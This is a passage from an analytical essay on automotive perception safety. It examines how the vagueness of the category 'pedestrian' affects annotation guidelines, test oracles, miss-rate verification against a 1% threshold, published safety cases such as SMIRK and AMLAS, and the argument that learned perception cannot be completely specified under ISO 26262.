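Defining a pedestrian as someone upright and walking made the requirement clearer but less correct, and exact measurements don't remove this conflict. A team could define a pedestrian as a human figure at least 60 centimetres tall, upright, with at least one foot touching the ground. Annotators would rarely disagree about who qualifies, but the definition leaves out a crawling toddler, a woman in a wheelchair with her feet on the footrests, and a boy on his father's shoulders.

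Salay and Czarnecki recognise this in their own conditions. Someone in a wheelchair, with one arm and a head hidden behind another object, is a pedestrian who fails nearly every part of Ped1. They also propose a necessary condition, that a pedestrian is less than 8 feet (about 2.4 metres) tall, but claim only that it holds with high likelihood. A stilt-walker at a street festival, for example, is taller than that. A sensor can measure height, but the car must avoid hitting people, and height is only a sign that something is a person.

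The conflict is worse at some boundaries than at others. A deliberately wide definition, such as "any living person who is not inside an enclosed vehicle, in any posture and on any means of transport", has few borderline cases and clearly includes the toddler, the wheelchair user and the boy. But it puts someone on an electric scooter at 25 km/h in the same class as someone walking at 5 km/h, and the software that predicts where people will go needs to distinguish them.

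A team can deal with that by using different words for different requirements. The braking requirement can refer to persons in the wide sense, and the prediction requirement can use narrower classes such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist". The woman pushing a bicycle may still be a borderline case between those two classes, but she is clearly a person, which is all that matters for braking. Unambiguity and correctness are hardest to achieve together when a single noun has to serve several purposes.

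### Annotation instructions as working definitions

However the requirement defines "pedestrian", the network learns from the boxes that annotators draw according to their instructions. Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) argue in *RE for AI in Practice* that these instructions are themselves requirements, because they shape what the system learns. One of Jakobsson and Rohacova's interviewees said much the same about annotation guidelines.

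Another of their interviewees said that a person in a wheelchair takes up a smaller area than a person standing, and a child a smaller area than an adult, "so we define what a person is, min and max". The interviewee classed this definition as a performance requirement. But choosing the minimum is also a decision about meaning, because it determines who counts as a person.

Public datasets show how such decisions turn out. nuScenes is a widely used collection of driving recordings in which annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects. According to *data card nuScenes*, a summary of its contents, the boxes for people fall into seven categories, all with names beginning "human.pedestrian". The dataset's benchmark for comparing detectors has a single class called "pedestrian", which does not match those seven categories.

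| Category under "human.pedestrian" | Boxes | Share of the seven | Counts as "pedestrian" in the detection benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 208,240 | 93.7% | Yes |
| Construction worker | 9,161 | 4.1% | Yes |
| Child | 2,066 | 0.9% | Yes |
| Stroller | 1,072 | 0.5% | No |
| Police officer | 727 | 0.3% | Yes |
| Wheelchair | 503 | 0.2% | No |
| Personal mobility | 395 | 0.2% | No |

So wheelchair users are pedestrians according to the category names but aren't counted as pedestrians in the benchmark. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because police officers have fewer boxes than strollers and still count. Perhaps the organisers wanted a class of figures with similar shapes, which would be a sensible aim for a benchmark but a poor one for a safety requirement. A company that copied the benchmark's class into its requirement without checking it would have left out wheelchair users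 without anyone deciding to.

At least one other public dataset defines "pedestrian" differently, as a person travelling on foot, whether walking or running, and has a separate class for electric scooters, hoverboards and similar small vehicles. Under that definition, the woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian. A wheelchair user seems not to be, because she isn't on foot, and a man sitting on a bench is hard to classify because he isn't travelling. Construction workers count if they are walking about, although nuScenes gives them a separate category before merging them into the benchmark's pedestrian class. A detector trained on one of these datasets and tested on the other could therefore be marked wrong for following the definition used in its training data.

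Statues and reflections also need an instruction. "Pedestrian" isn't vague about a statue, which is not a person, but a statue may look like one at 80 metres, and the annotator has to know whether to label what the thing is or what it looks like. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using context here, for example a rule that a figure in a shop window is not a pedestrian because it may be a mannequin. A reflection in the same window is harder to handle because it shows a real pedestrian who is standing somewhere else, perhaps behind the car. A box drawn around her reflection would put her inside the shop.

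### What carmakers and suppliers report

Several interview studies describe how companies agree on such instructions. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company. One interviewee said that inconsistent classes had been a bigger problem than boxes a couple of pixels out of place. Hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently, so the same type of object would get one class in one image and another in the next. Someone from the interview on annotation said that annotators don't know what to do when something isn't stated explicitly. A third wondered whether an annotator in doubt should choose a class or mark the figure as unclear, and thought a wrong label might be worse than an unsure one.

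The researchers then held a workshop with 25 practitioners, who voted on which annotation problems mattered most. Consistency came first with five of the 31 votes on annotation (16%), and pixel precision got none. The runners-up got four votes each, so with this few votes the result is weak evidence that consistency matters most.

In *Requirements and Software Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues analysed the same interviews with 19 people to study requirements, so their findings are not independent confirmation. One participant said that annotators labelling whether another vehicle was "in our lane" became confused when a car was changing lanes. This resembles the kerb problem, because the car crosses the line gradually. Another participant said it was hard to give an outside partner a detailed list of classes and accuracy levels in advance, and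 that the specification had to develop through experiments with the supplier.

In the most recent of these studies, Saeeda and colleagues held 19 interviews with 20 participants from six companies and four research organisations between September 2024 and February 2025. Ambiguous instructions and gaps in the coverage of edge cases (rare or unclear situations) each came up in more than 15 of the interviews. One example is doubt about whether a construction worker is a pedestrian. The doubt probably arises because he is working in the road, but he is also a person on foot there, so a short definition could settle it.

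One quality expert in the study was more pessimistic, saying it was "impossible to define unambiguous annotation requirements" because images are inherently ambiguous. That objection is about missing information rather than the meaning of the words. The same expert came closer to the problem with the word itself by saying that the more you try to pin down edge cases, the more exceptions you find, as Waismann would have expected. Another participant said that guidelines can't be concise and also cover every detail.

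The remedies that Saeeda and colleagues collected are mostly ways of managing decisions. Teams test draft guidelines on annotators and revise the parts the annotators find difficult. Annotators take unclear cases to an expert, and someone records the answer. Teams label each batch with the version number of the rules it followed. The result resembles case law, with a short written rule and a growing file of rulings. But each new ruling can make older labels wrong. One participant described sending finished batches back because the team had added a property, and another estimated that fixing errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly would have.

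For their thesis, Jakobsson and Rohacova interviewed ten people from a carmaker, its suppliers and research institutes. They found that all ten write requirements in natural language, and that the annotation companies work largely from the client's guidelines and numerical targets. Only three people answered the survey meant to check these findings. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Challenges Encountered When Specifying Training Data and Runtime Monitors*, interviewed ten people in the car and telecommunications industries and found the same gap with the word "road". One interviewee said that requiring the images to contain a road leaves it unclear what properties the road should have.

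Researchers from two universities in Gothenburg contributed to all of these studies, and many of the interviewees work for European firms, so the studies' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests. The studies are good evidence that practitioners find category words troublesome, but none of the researchers measured how often two annotators disagree about whether someone is a pedestrian.

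### Uncertainty about the concept

Czarnecki and Salay's paper on perceptual uncertainty offers a place to put such a measurement. They compare perception to measuring a physical quantity. Engineers who measure things have largely stopped claiming that a result is accurate, because they can't know the true value, and instead list the sources of error and estimate how uncertain the result is. Czarnecki and Salay want developers to do the same for perception, and they name seven sources of uncertainty:

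- the concept, whose definition different people may interpret differently
- the situations used in development, which may not cover the concept and the ODD
- the scene, where distance, darkness or an obstruction may hide what matters
- the sensor
- the labels
- the trained model
- the difference between development and real operation

Uncertainty about the concept comes first because it affects both data collection and labelling. If nobody is sure whether scooter riders are pedestrians, developers won't know whether to collect images of them, and annotators will label the images they get inconsistently. Both problems affect the trained model. Collecting more images doesn't help, because annotators will have the same doubt about the new ones.

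Czarnecki and Salay suggest two ways to assess conceptual uncertainty. Experts can review the definition, or the team can have several annotators label the same images, count how often they disagree, and ask them why. The count alone isn't enough, because annotators also disagree when the image is poor or someone clicks the wrong class. Suppose two annotators give different classes to 6% of all figures, but to only 2% of those that are close, well lit and in full view. Most of the disagreement then probably comes from the scene or the sensor, and the remaining 2% is a rough upper limit on the disagreement caused by the word. These numbers are invented, and the short position paper reports none.

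A low disagreement figure can also be misleading. Annotators who all had the same trainer may agree perfectly about scooter riders, while the customer who wrote the requirement would have said the opposite. The experts who review the definition should therefore include someone from each company that relies on it.

The comparison with measurement also doesn't quite fit. A table has a length even if nobody can measure it exactly, but it is only on the epistemic view that a borderline case has a hidden answer for annotators to be uncertain about. Whether or not that view is correct, the team can use the statistics to find the cases that need a ruling.

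### Is agreement on clear cases enough?

A practical engineer might say that this discussion gives too much attention to unusual cases. Nearly everyone a car meets is clearly a pedestrian or clearly not one, people have used the word for centuries without a definition, and a detector that handled all the clear cases would be very good.

Much of this reply is right. A few inconsistent labels among 200,000 probably make little difference to training. An undecided case also doesn't matter when the car should do the same thing either way, as with the woman and her bicycle. The reply also applies early in development, when a detector still misses many people everyone would call pedestrians.

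This reply is weaker where the doubtful cases are common or dangerous. In nuScenes about one person box in 25 belongs to a construction worker, and the share must be far higher near roadworks, so a company that hasn't decided whether construction workers count as pedestrians has left a significant gap in its definition. The man getting out of his car is a doubtful case just as he steps into traffic. The reply also fails when money or approval depends on a narrow margin. If the contract allows a miss rate of 1%, a disagreement over a group that makes up 4% of the people can decide whether the detector passes, so the two companies need to settle it before they see the results.

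## Whether a requirement about pedestrians can be verified

To verify the running example, a tester needs a test set, a test oracle and a pass threshold. The test set is the images on which the tester runs the detector. The test oracle is whatever decides, for each image, whether the detector's output is correct. The tester then compares the miss rate with the 1% threshold to decide whether the detector passes.

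The oracle for the coffee maker's "warm" setting is a thermometer, which a tester can read without interpreting "warm". The oracle for the detector is a file of boxes that annotators drew by following their instructions. They had to either box each figure or leave it out, including the man halfway out of his car. The 1% makes the threshold exact, but the oracle's answer for a borderline figure is whatever the annotator happened to choose.

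Changing the oracle can change the test result even when the product stays the same. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) cites a medical study in which three retinal specialists provided the labels. The same model's errors fell by 30% when the researchers replaced the specialists' majority-vote labels with labels the same specialists had adjudicated.

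Some oracles contain answers picked at random. *BMD-45* (2026), a dataset of vehicles filmed by traffic cameras, used a vote among several annotators to decide each vehicle's class. Fewer than 0.5% of the votes tied, and those ties were broken at random. A detector tested on those vehicles can be marked wrong for giving a class that received as many votes as the recorded one.

In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues discuss the same difficulty for robots that must stop when a person comes near. They point out that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, and give "what defines a human?" as an example. This makes it very difficult to test the result against the "(fuzzy) specification". They add that the training data then serve as the specification. But if the same annotators also label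 the test images, the test mainly measures whether the detector has learned their labelling habits.

### One detector, two verdicts

Suppose a test set contains 98,000 clear pedestrians and 2,000 borderline figures, and the detector misses 400 of the clear pedestrians and 700 of the borderline figures. A higher miss rate on borderline figures is plausible because annotators probably labelled such figures inconsistently in the training data too.

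If the borderline figures count as pedestrians, the miss rate is 1,100 / 100,000 = 1.10%, and the detector fails. If they don't, the rate is 400 / 98,000 = 0.41%, and it passes easily. With all the borderline figures counted, the detector could miss at most 600 of them and still pass.

More images would not close the gap between the two ways of counting, which is 0.69 percentage points and would be about as large with a million figures. Chance accounts for little of it. With 100,000 figures, chance typically shifts a measured rate of 1.10% by less than 0.1 points, assuming that misses are independent.

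Counting all the borderline figures and counting none of them are only two of the permissible sharpenings of "pedestrian". Suppose 1,200 of the borderline figures are people on kick scooters, of whom the detector misses 500, and the other 800 are people getting out of cars, of whom it misses 200. There are then four ways to count:

| Borderline figures that count | Misses | Pedestrians | Miss rate | Verdict at 1% |
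|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 98,000 | 0.41% | Pass |
| People getting out of cars | 600 | 98,800 | 0.61% | Pass |
| Scooter riders | 900 | 99,200 | 0.91% | Pass |
| Both groups | 1,100 | 100,000 | 1.10% | Fail |

Fine's account of vague statements suggests that a verdict is safe if it holds on every permissible way of making "pedestrian" precise. If the detector passes on some of these and fails on others, the test doesn't show whether it meets the requirement, and the supplier shouldn't claim that it does.

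The table also shows that the detector passes if the customer and the supplier agree that scooter riders are not pedestrians, however they classify people getting out of cars. If they agree that scooter riders are pedestrians, they still have to decide whether people getting out of cars are too.

A tester who doesn't want to sort the borderline figures into groups can instead calculate the miss rate for the worst-case boundary, which counts the borderline figures the detector missed as pedestrians and excludes the ones it found. That rate is 1,100 / 98,700 = 1.11%. To pass with this boundary, the detector could miss at most 585 borderline figures. The calculation is slightly too strict, because a sensible boundary treats similar figures alike and so wouldn't match the detector's mistakes so closely.

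Annotators also have to decide which figures are borderline, and some of those decisions will themselves be doubtful. When in doubt, they can safely list a figure as borderline. If they list a clear pedestrian by mistake, the verdict has to hold on all the old sharpenings and some new ones. This may turn a pass into an undecided result, but it can't create a false pass.

The supplier has to use the same sharpening of "pedestrian" for both requirements, so arguing for the narrowest meaning does not always help it. If no borderline figure is a pedestrian, the 1,300 that the detector found are false alarms, which count against the companion requirement.

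Under this rule, whether the requirement can be verified seems to depend on which detector the supplier delivers. On every sharpening, a detector that missed only 300 borderline figures and 400 clear pedestrians would pass, and one that missed 1,500 clear pedestrians would fail, so a tester could safely judge either without a better definition of "pedestrian". But a reviewer is supposed to judge verifiability from the wording, usually before the product exists. The writer can fix this by adding that the miss rate must not exceed 1% whether or not the listed borderline figures count as pedestrians, in which case the detector in the earlier example would fail.

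### How published safety work words its requirements

The AMLAS guidance contains example requirements for pedestrian detection, and three other publications apply similar methods to particular systems. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues, 2020) sets out requirements for a car approaching a British pedestrian crossing in daylight. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) derives requirements for a network that finds lane markings on an American highway.

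| Work | Requirement and numbers | Evidence offered | What settles the category word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Each box at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole pedestrian | None, since it is an example in a guide | Nothing |
| Gauerhof and colleagues | At 50 m from the crossing, identify pedestrians on or close to it; miss them in no more than 1 in 5 frames; locate them within 50 cm | Average miss rate of 29% on a public dataset that the researchers found insufficient | The labels that came with the dataset |
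| Borg and colleagues | Within 80 m, 93% accuracy and at most 0.1% false alarms per image; within 50 m, at most 7% missed | 94.4%, 0.015% and 3.2% on simulated images | A catalogue of eight simulated people |
| Shahbeigi and colleagues | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 | Derivation of the numbers, without test results | A minimum length of 30 cm for a lane marking |

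Richard Hawkins co-wrote three of these works, and Borg and colleagues adapted many of their requirements from the two earlier ones. The similarities between the works are therefore weak evidence of how the industry as a whole writes requirements.

Hawkins and colleagues show how to turn "identifying a pedestrian" into something a developer can measure by requiring that a bounding box be at most 10% wider and 10% higher than the ideal box. This limit is demanding, because a box that is 10% too large in both dimensions still has an intersection over union (IoU) of 1 / 1.21, or about 0.83, with the ideal box, while testers commonly accept 0.5. But the limit applies only to boxes that the detector produces, so a detector that produces none complies with it. Excluding such a detector takes another of the guide's example requirements, such as the one to identify any person in a defined area with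 an accuracy of at least 0.93.

The 10% limit also depends on what counts as part of a pedestrian. People might agree that a woman pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian but disagree about whether the bicycle belongs in her bounding box. Suppose that, seen from the side, she is 0.6 metres wide alone and 1.8 metres wide with the bicycle. If the annotator's box includes the bicycle and the detector's box doesn't, the IoU is about 0.33, and a tester using the 0.5 rule would record a miss.

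Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people implicitly want from a perception component and the explicit requirements that developers use. They consider it very hard to write a complete set of requirements for an open environment.

Gauerhof and colleagues derive their 50 metres from the distance a car needs to stop comfortably from 60 km/h, assuming it loses 20 km/h per second. Braking at that rate takes only about 25 metres, so the rest is presumably reaction time or safety margin. They define "close to the crossing" as within one metre, but they don't define "pedestrian". They require all pedestrians in the data to be "correctly labelled" without giving a test for when a label is correct.

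The evidence comes from JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. It includes children and a man pushing a buggy, but the researchers noticed that it leaves out people with disabilities, people running and people carrying umbrellas. They also found no account of how anyone had checked the bounding boxes. The miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, was 29.03% for pedestrians more than 50 pixels high and 46.78% for those between 50 and 75 pixels.

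Most of the pedestrians in these videos were much closer than 50 metres, so the test set could not show whether the detector met the requirement at that distance. The researchers also lacked the software to check the limit of one miss in five frames. The undecided meaning of "pedestrian" was a minor obstacle here, because the test set was inadequate for reasons unrelated to borderline cases.

Shahbeigi and colleagues start from the requirement that the car stay within its safe area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. From this they derive that the error in the car's estimate of its sideways position must not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive frames. They then derive limits on the network's recall, which is the share of real lane markings it finds, and its precision, which is the share of reported markings that are real.

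Readers can use the derivation to check the numbers, and some of them are questionable. The researchers first calculate a minimum accuracy of 0.973, then choose 0.889 after allowing for safeguards elsewhere in the system and for validation results they don't report. The lower threshold permits about four times as many errors. They also require the "mean squared error" of the positions to be below 0.66 metres. Mean squared error is measured in square metres, and a limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of 0.81 metres, which is more than the error it is meant to prevent. The unit is easy to correct once someone notices the mistake.

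The category word is harder to define. The researchers exclude anything shorter than 30 centimetres, which they give as the minimum length of a standard broken marking, so that debris and fragments of worn paint don't count. This settles many doubtful cases and is probably easier to write than any rule for pedestrians, because road authorities paint markings to a standard. But a three-metre line that has lost most of its paint meets the limit and may still be a borderline marking, because the limit doesn't specify how much paint has to be left.

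### Whether SMIRK settles the word by fiat

Borg and colleagues' tests include no borderline pedestrians. The operational design domain is a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one person. That person is always one of eight figures from the simulator's catalogue: three women and three men in different styles of clothing, a boy and a male construction worker. The other objects are a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder. The simulator records which pixels belong to the figure, so no annotator has to make that decision.

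In effect, "pedestrian" means "one of these eight figures". The construction worker, about whom practitioners had doubts, is a pedestrian because he is on the list. Nobody can be halfway out of a car or pushing a bicycle, because the domain contains no other cars and no bicycles. The requirements cover only upright poses, so SMIRK isn't designed to brake for someone sitting or lying on the road. Although this definition is stipulated, it allowed independent testers to compare the detector's output with a definite answer in each of 208,884 images.

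The simulator determined which figures were pedestrians, but the testers still had things to argue about. In one image, the simulator's box was much taller than the visible person, probably because a single pixel of the figure showed below the arm. The detector's smaller box had an IoU of 0.3, so the matching rule required the testers to record a false alarm even though the detector had found a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues note that braking would have been the right response.

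A definite oracle and an exact threshold are also not enough to verify a requirement if the tester applies a different threshold. The written requirement is that in 99% of sequences of five images, the detector must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image, so at most 1% of sequences may contain two or more misses. The results, however, use a limit of 3%. The complete system scored 2.3%, which meets that limit but not the written requirement.

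The high rate comes from a part of SMIRK called the safety cage, which rejects images that look unlike the training data. It is meant to stop the car braking for things like traffic cones. It rejected all of the basic shapes, but also some people. The only adult man in the final test images was the construction worker, whom the system missed 54 times out of about 67,600 without the safety cage and 2,600 times with it. The training images showed two men and a woman in ordinary clothes, so the safety cage sometimes rejected him as unfamiliar, even though the catalogue included him among the pedestrians.

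Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed well under 1% of the pedestrians, and the complete system missed about 2%. If the running example's requirement applied to these simulated roads, the detector would pass and the complete system would fail. Both verdicts would hold on every sharpening, because the catalogue permits only one sharpening.

Defining the word by fiat works less well outside the simulator. Real country roads have wheelchair users, riders who have stopped to push their bicycles, and people lying injured after a crash. A car will encounter these people even if the company's definition excludes them. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the objects in their tests have very limited variety, and telling a boy from a pyramid is much easier than telling him from a shop mannequin. Narrowing the word made the requirement verifiable for their demonstrator, which they say must never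 be used in a real vehicle. The same definition would fail the criterion of correctness in a real car.

### How rare borderline cases would have to be

The constructed example assumes that 2% of figures are borderline. If the real share is much lower, the objection that such cases are too rare to matter may be right.

Let *L* be the permitted miss rate, *m* the detector's miss rate on clear pedestrians and *b* the share of borderline figures in the test set. Even a detector that misses every borderline figure will pass as long as

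(1 − b) × m + b ≤ L, which is the same as b ≤ (L − m) / (1 − m)

In the example, *m* is 0.41% and *L* is 1%, so the verdict is safe if at most about 0.59% of the figures are borderline. If the detector missed 0.9% of the clear pedestrians, the verdict would be safe only if at most about 0.1% of the figures were borderline.

The most extensive recent evidence on labels comes from *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026), in which at least 11 annotators per object chose new class labels for four widely used datasets. In Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, the new majority label differed from the original for 85 objects, or 0.1% of the original objects. In KITTI, another driving dataset, it differed for 1,026, or 2.6%. That share fell to 1.2% when the researchers considered only objects at least 40 pixels high on which the new annotators largely agreed.

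The two driving datasets fall on opposite sides of 0.59%, so they don't settle the objection. Their percentages also measure something slightly different, because they cover cars and other objects as well as people and include plain mistakes in the original labels. However, a human figure on which the new annotators split six to five doesn't count as an error if the majority matched the old label.

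Missing boxes were far more common than wrong classes. In the new annotation, objects that originally had no box amounted to 8.4% of the original total in Cityscapes and 57.4% in KITTI. Many of these objects in KITTI were small, and its creators had deliberately left some areas unlabelled as "don't care" regions. With the stricter selection, the share for KITTI was 2.4%. A team checking its oracle should probably look for people without boxes before debating borderline cases.

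Penquitt and colleagues also found that the new labels changed detectors' scores considerably but left their ranking mostly the same. The choice between two detectors is therefore less likely to depend on the labels than a check against a requirement, which compares one detector's score with a fixed limit.

Other studies suggest that most disagreement among annotators about people has little to do with the meaning of a word. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) found that annotators disagreed most about pedestrians who were far away, poorly lit or partly hidden in a crowd. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), four of five annotators labelled one of two neighbouring figures a pedestrian and the other a bicycle, while the fifth did the reverse. The researchers attributed this to a clear mistake by the fifth annotator, who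 seems to have mixed up the two figures.

Agreement rates are available for vehicle labels, but they don't transfer easily to pedestrians, because people may well find it easier to recognise a pedestrian than to tell apart the many kinds of vehicle in a busy city. In *BMD-45*, the annotators' class labels matched the consensus about 87% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was about 0.86.

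*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the problem with "pedestrian" itself. It describes a common rule that counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian rather than a rider. A cyclist with one foot down at a red light is therefore a pedestrian while waiting. The rule is definite, but in some of the paper's images it is impossible to see whether the foot touches the ground.

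They also give a formula for how ambiguous a figure is. Annotators answer whether it is a human being with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". If *n* people answer, *y* of them say yes and *q* can't tell, the ambiguity is

α = 1 − (1 − q/n) × 2 × |y/(n − q) − ½|

The value is 0 if everyone says yes and 1 if the answers are evenly split or nobody can tell. With six "yes", two "no" and two "can't tell" answers, it is 1 − 0.8 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.6. The researchers used a trained model to estimate the answers instead of collecting them, so their values are predictions of disagreement.

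Removing the most ambiguous figures from the test set improved every measure of performance. The treatment of doubtful figures can therefore change a detector's score on real images as well as in an invented example. But deleting them is a poor way to make a safety requirement verifiable. A disproportionate number of them were partly hidden people, so a detector tested without them could pass while missing people behind parked cars. These scores also don't show how often the word "pedestrian" causes the ambiguity, because the question was whether a figure was human. A cyclist with one foot down is plainly human, even if it is unclear whether they count as a pedestrian.

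None of these studies isolates the disagreement that would decide the objection. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) distinguishes accuracy, which compares a label with a known right answer, from consistency, which compares annotators with each other. A borderline case may have no right answer, but a team can still measure how consistently annotators label it.

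Czarnecki and Salay suggest giving several annotators the same images, which would work here with some precautions. The team would draw a random sample of figures from the operational design domain and show each one both close up and with the surrounding video, to rule out poor visibility. The annotators should work separately and without a suggested class, since Penquitt and colleagues found that people tend to accept suggestions, although the effect was weak or absent in KITTI. They should also all see the same boxes. If they drew their own, the team would have to match the boxes first, and *Quantifying Annotation Agreement in Object Detection with Optimal Transport* (2026) warns that the usual overlap thresholds discard information about how far apart two annotations are.

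After correcting obvious slips, the team would count the figures on which the annotators still disagreed and compare their share with (L − m) / (1 − m), which is 0.59% in the constructed example. A fairly small sample might be enough in that case, because if the annotators agreed on all of about 510 randomly chosen figures, the team could be 95% confident that they would disagree on fewer than 0.59% of figures in that domain. If they disagreed on a few, the team would need a larger sample. If the share were clearly above 0.59%, the companies would have to decide which of the disputed figures count as pedestrians.

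## The argument that perception cannot be completely specified

Safety researchers have argued since at least 2012 that nobody can write a complete specification for perception, meaning one that fixes exactly one correct output for every legal input. Two companies can settle every disputed figure in a test set and still have no rule for getting from an image to the right answer. Later papers usually trace the argument to *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, by Spanfelner, Richter and four colleagues (2012). All six worked for the testing company TÜV SÜD or the supplier Bosch, and their main example is a radar system with no neural network.

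### Deductive models

On the way down the V-model, engineers turn a safety goal into system requirements and then software requirements. Each step depends on a belief about how the world works, which Spanfelner and colleagues call a deductive model. Their example is the goal that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. Nobody can test for "unintended", so the engineers might write instead that the brake must not activate if the system detects no obstacle. This assumes that the absence of an obstacle is what makes braking unintended. Another deductive model must connect "obstacle" to something a sensor can detect, such as an object on a certain path.

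Even the safety goal depends on a deduction. The real aim is to avoid harming road users, and some unintended braking harms nobody.

A deductive model is complete if everything at the upper level corresponds to something at the lower one. For anti-lock brakes and stability control, physical models are complete enough to derive a full technical specification. A function that reacts to other road users must also interpret what they are doing and predict what they will do next, and the models for this rest on assumptions that sometimes fail.

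### The airbag and the pothole

An oversimplified model treats things as the same when the system needs to tell them apart. An airbag should open in an accident and stay shut otherwise, but its software can't observe an accident. Engineers therefore model an accident as an acceleration above some threshold in a certain direction. A pothole can produce the same acceleration. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole set off an airbag, which led to a crash. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the software had followed its specification.

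Engineers can at least inspect an oversimplification. They know that they have replaced "accident" with a number, so they can work out which accelerations could come from either a crash or a pothole. The overlap is usually too small to matter much in practice.

An underspecified model is one that engineers know only from samples. For object recognition, they choose some distinguishing features, collect examples labelled with the correct class, and let an algorithm generalise to everything else. Thousands of hours of labelled driving video still cover only a tiny part of what a car may encounter, and nothing specifies the right answers for the rest. The generalisation may also be wrong in a way the samples don't reveal. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line that closely fits a few points from a sine wave but can't fit the rest of the wave, whatever its slope.

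Nobody can judge the effect of this kind of gap in advance, because the finished model doesn't exist until the developers have chosen an algorithm, built much of the system and tuned it on the samples.

### The gap in the V-model

For a learned component, the safety goals and system requirements concern a particular task, such as braking for vehicles, but the software requirements describe a general-purpose algorithm that could equally learn an unrelated task, such as sorting fruit. Only training connects the algorithm to the task. The V-model therefore has a missing step between the system requirements and the software requirements. Only the sample data specify that step, and they specify it only partly.

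The same step is missing on the right arm. A team can show that every untrained neuron behaves as a neuron should, but this is no evidence that the car will brake for the right things. Testing the trained network on the samples shows only that it agrees with the samples. Spanfelner and colleagues conclude that the useful tests compare the trained system with the safety goals.

Their remedy is to accept some errors and show that they are rare enough, as ISO 26262 already allows for random hardware failures. In their radar example, the system can mistake drink cans and gully covers for cars. The team could restrict the function to moving objects. Alternatively, the team could estimate how often a can will lie at the wrong angle and distance while the car approaches at a critical speed, and tolerate the error if this is rare enough.

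### Salay and Czarnecki's premises

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, applied this reasoning to machine learning, and Salay and Czarnecki expanded it in their 2018 report. The argument has four premises:

- Cars drive in a human world, so they must perceive human categories such as "pedestrian".
- Rules capture such categories only in part, and examples have to supply the rest.
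- ISO 26262 assumes that engineers have completely specified each component, so that they can verify every refinement against the level above.
- A training set is not an adequate substitute for a specification.

Learned perception therefore can't satisfy the standard as written. Salay and colleagues would still allow it. They recommend relaxing the demand for complete specification where a function depends on perception, and requiring partial specifications where possible.

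Salay and Czarnecki support the premise about rules with a single 2006 review, by Rouder and Ratcliff, of psychological theories about whether people categorise things by rules or by remembered examples. Those theories concern how people reach their answers, but a rule that nobody has in mind could still describe the answers correctly, just as a grammar can describe the speech of people who have never studied one. Salay and Czarnecki's own failure to write a rule that covers a wheelchair user is arguably better evidence.

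The premise that ISO 26262 requires one correct output for every input is an interpretation. The quoted clause requires only that a specification describe software units "to the level of detail necessary for their implementation". The stronger requirement comes from the logic of the V-model, since nobody can verify a refinement on inputs for which the level above gives no answer. The 2017 paper also accepts that a high-level requirement to "identify pedestrians" can be complete, although abstract, and that the difficulty begins at lower levels. But even the high-level requirement doesn't settle whether a man halfway out of his car is a pedestrian.

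The premise about training sets is better supported. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, while a training set labels a finite number of images that may not be representative. Dangerous situations are often rare, so the set may contain too few of them. Training also doesn't verify the network, because it is designed to make the network's outputs match the training set.

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, by contrast, Banks and Ashmore (2019) treat training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements, because the data determine how a network behaves. They draw a comparison with aircraft software, where engineers break high-level requirements down into low-level ones that tell a programmer what to write. They list nine areas where a team needs confidence in the data, including whether the data are sufficient, unbiased, consistent and faithful to the intent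 of the high-level requirement.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Banks and Ashmore accept that nobody can write down a learned component's exact behaviour, and they call their nine areas a bare minimum. Calling the data a requirement gives reviewers something to check, though it doesn't make the data a good requirement.

### How many ISO 26262 methods survive

Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure how much the missing specification matters. The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 lists 83 software methods, from coding rules to kinds of test. It marks each as highly recommended, recommended or neither at each of four risk levels, called ASIL A to D, with D the highest. For each verification or testing method, they judged whether engineers could still use it under a given condition. The score for one risk level *a* is

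S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where both sums run over the methods *m* of one type. C is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 if it isn't, and R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one. They then averaged the scores for the four levels.

A table of four error-handling methods that they reproduce from the standard shows how the weighting works, although these methods belong to neither of the types counted. At ASIL C, one of the four is highly recommended and three are recommended, so the weights add up to 5. Losing the highly recommended method would reduce the score to 3/5, or 0.6, while losing one of the others would reduce it only to 0.8.

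| Condition | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the model | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but people cannot interpret the model | 0.26 | 0.97 |

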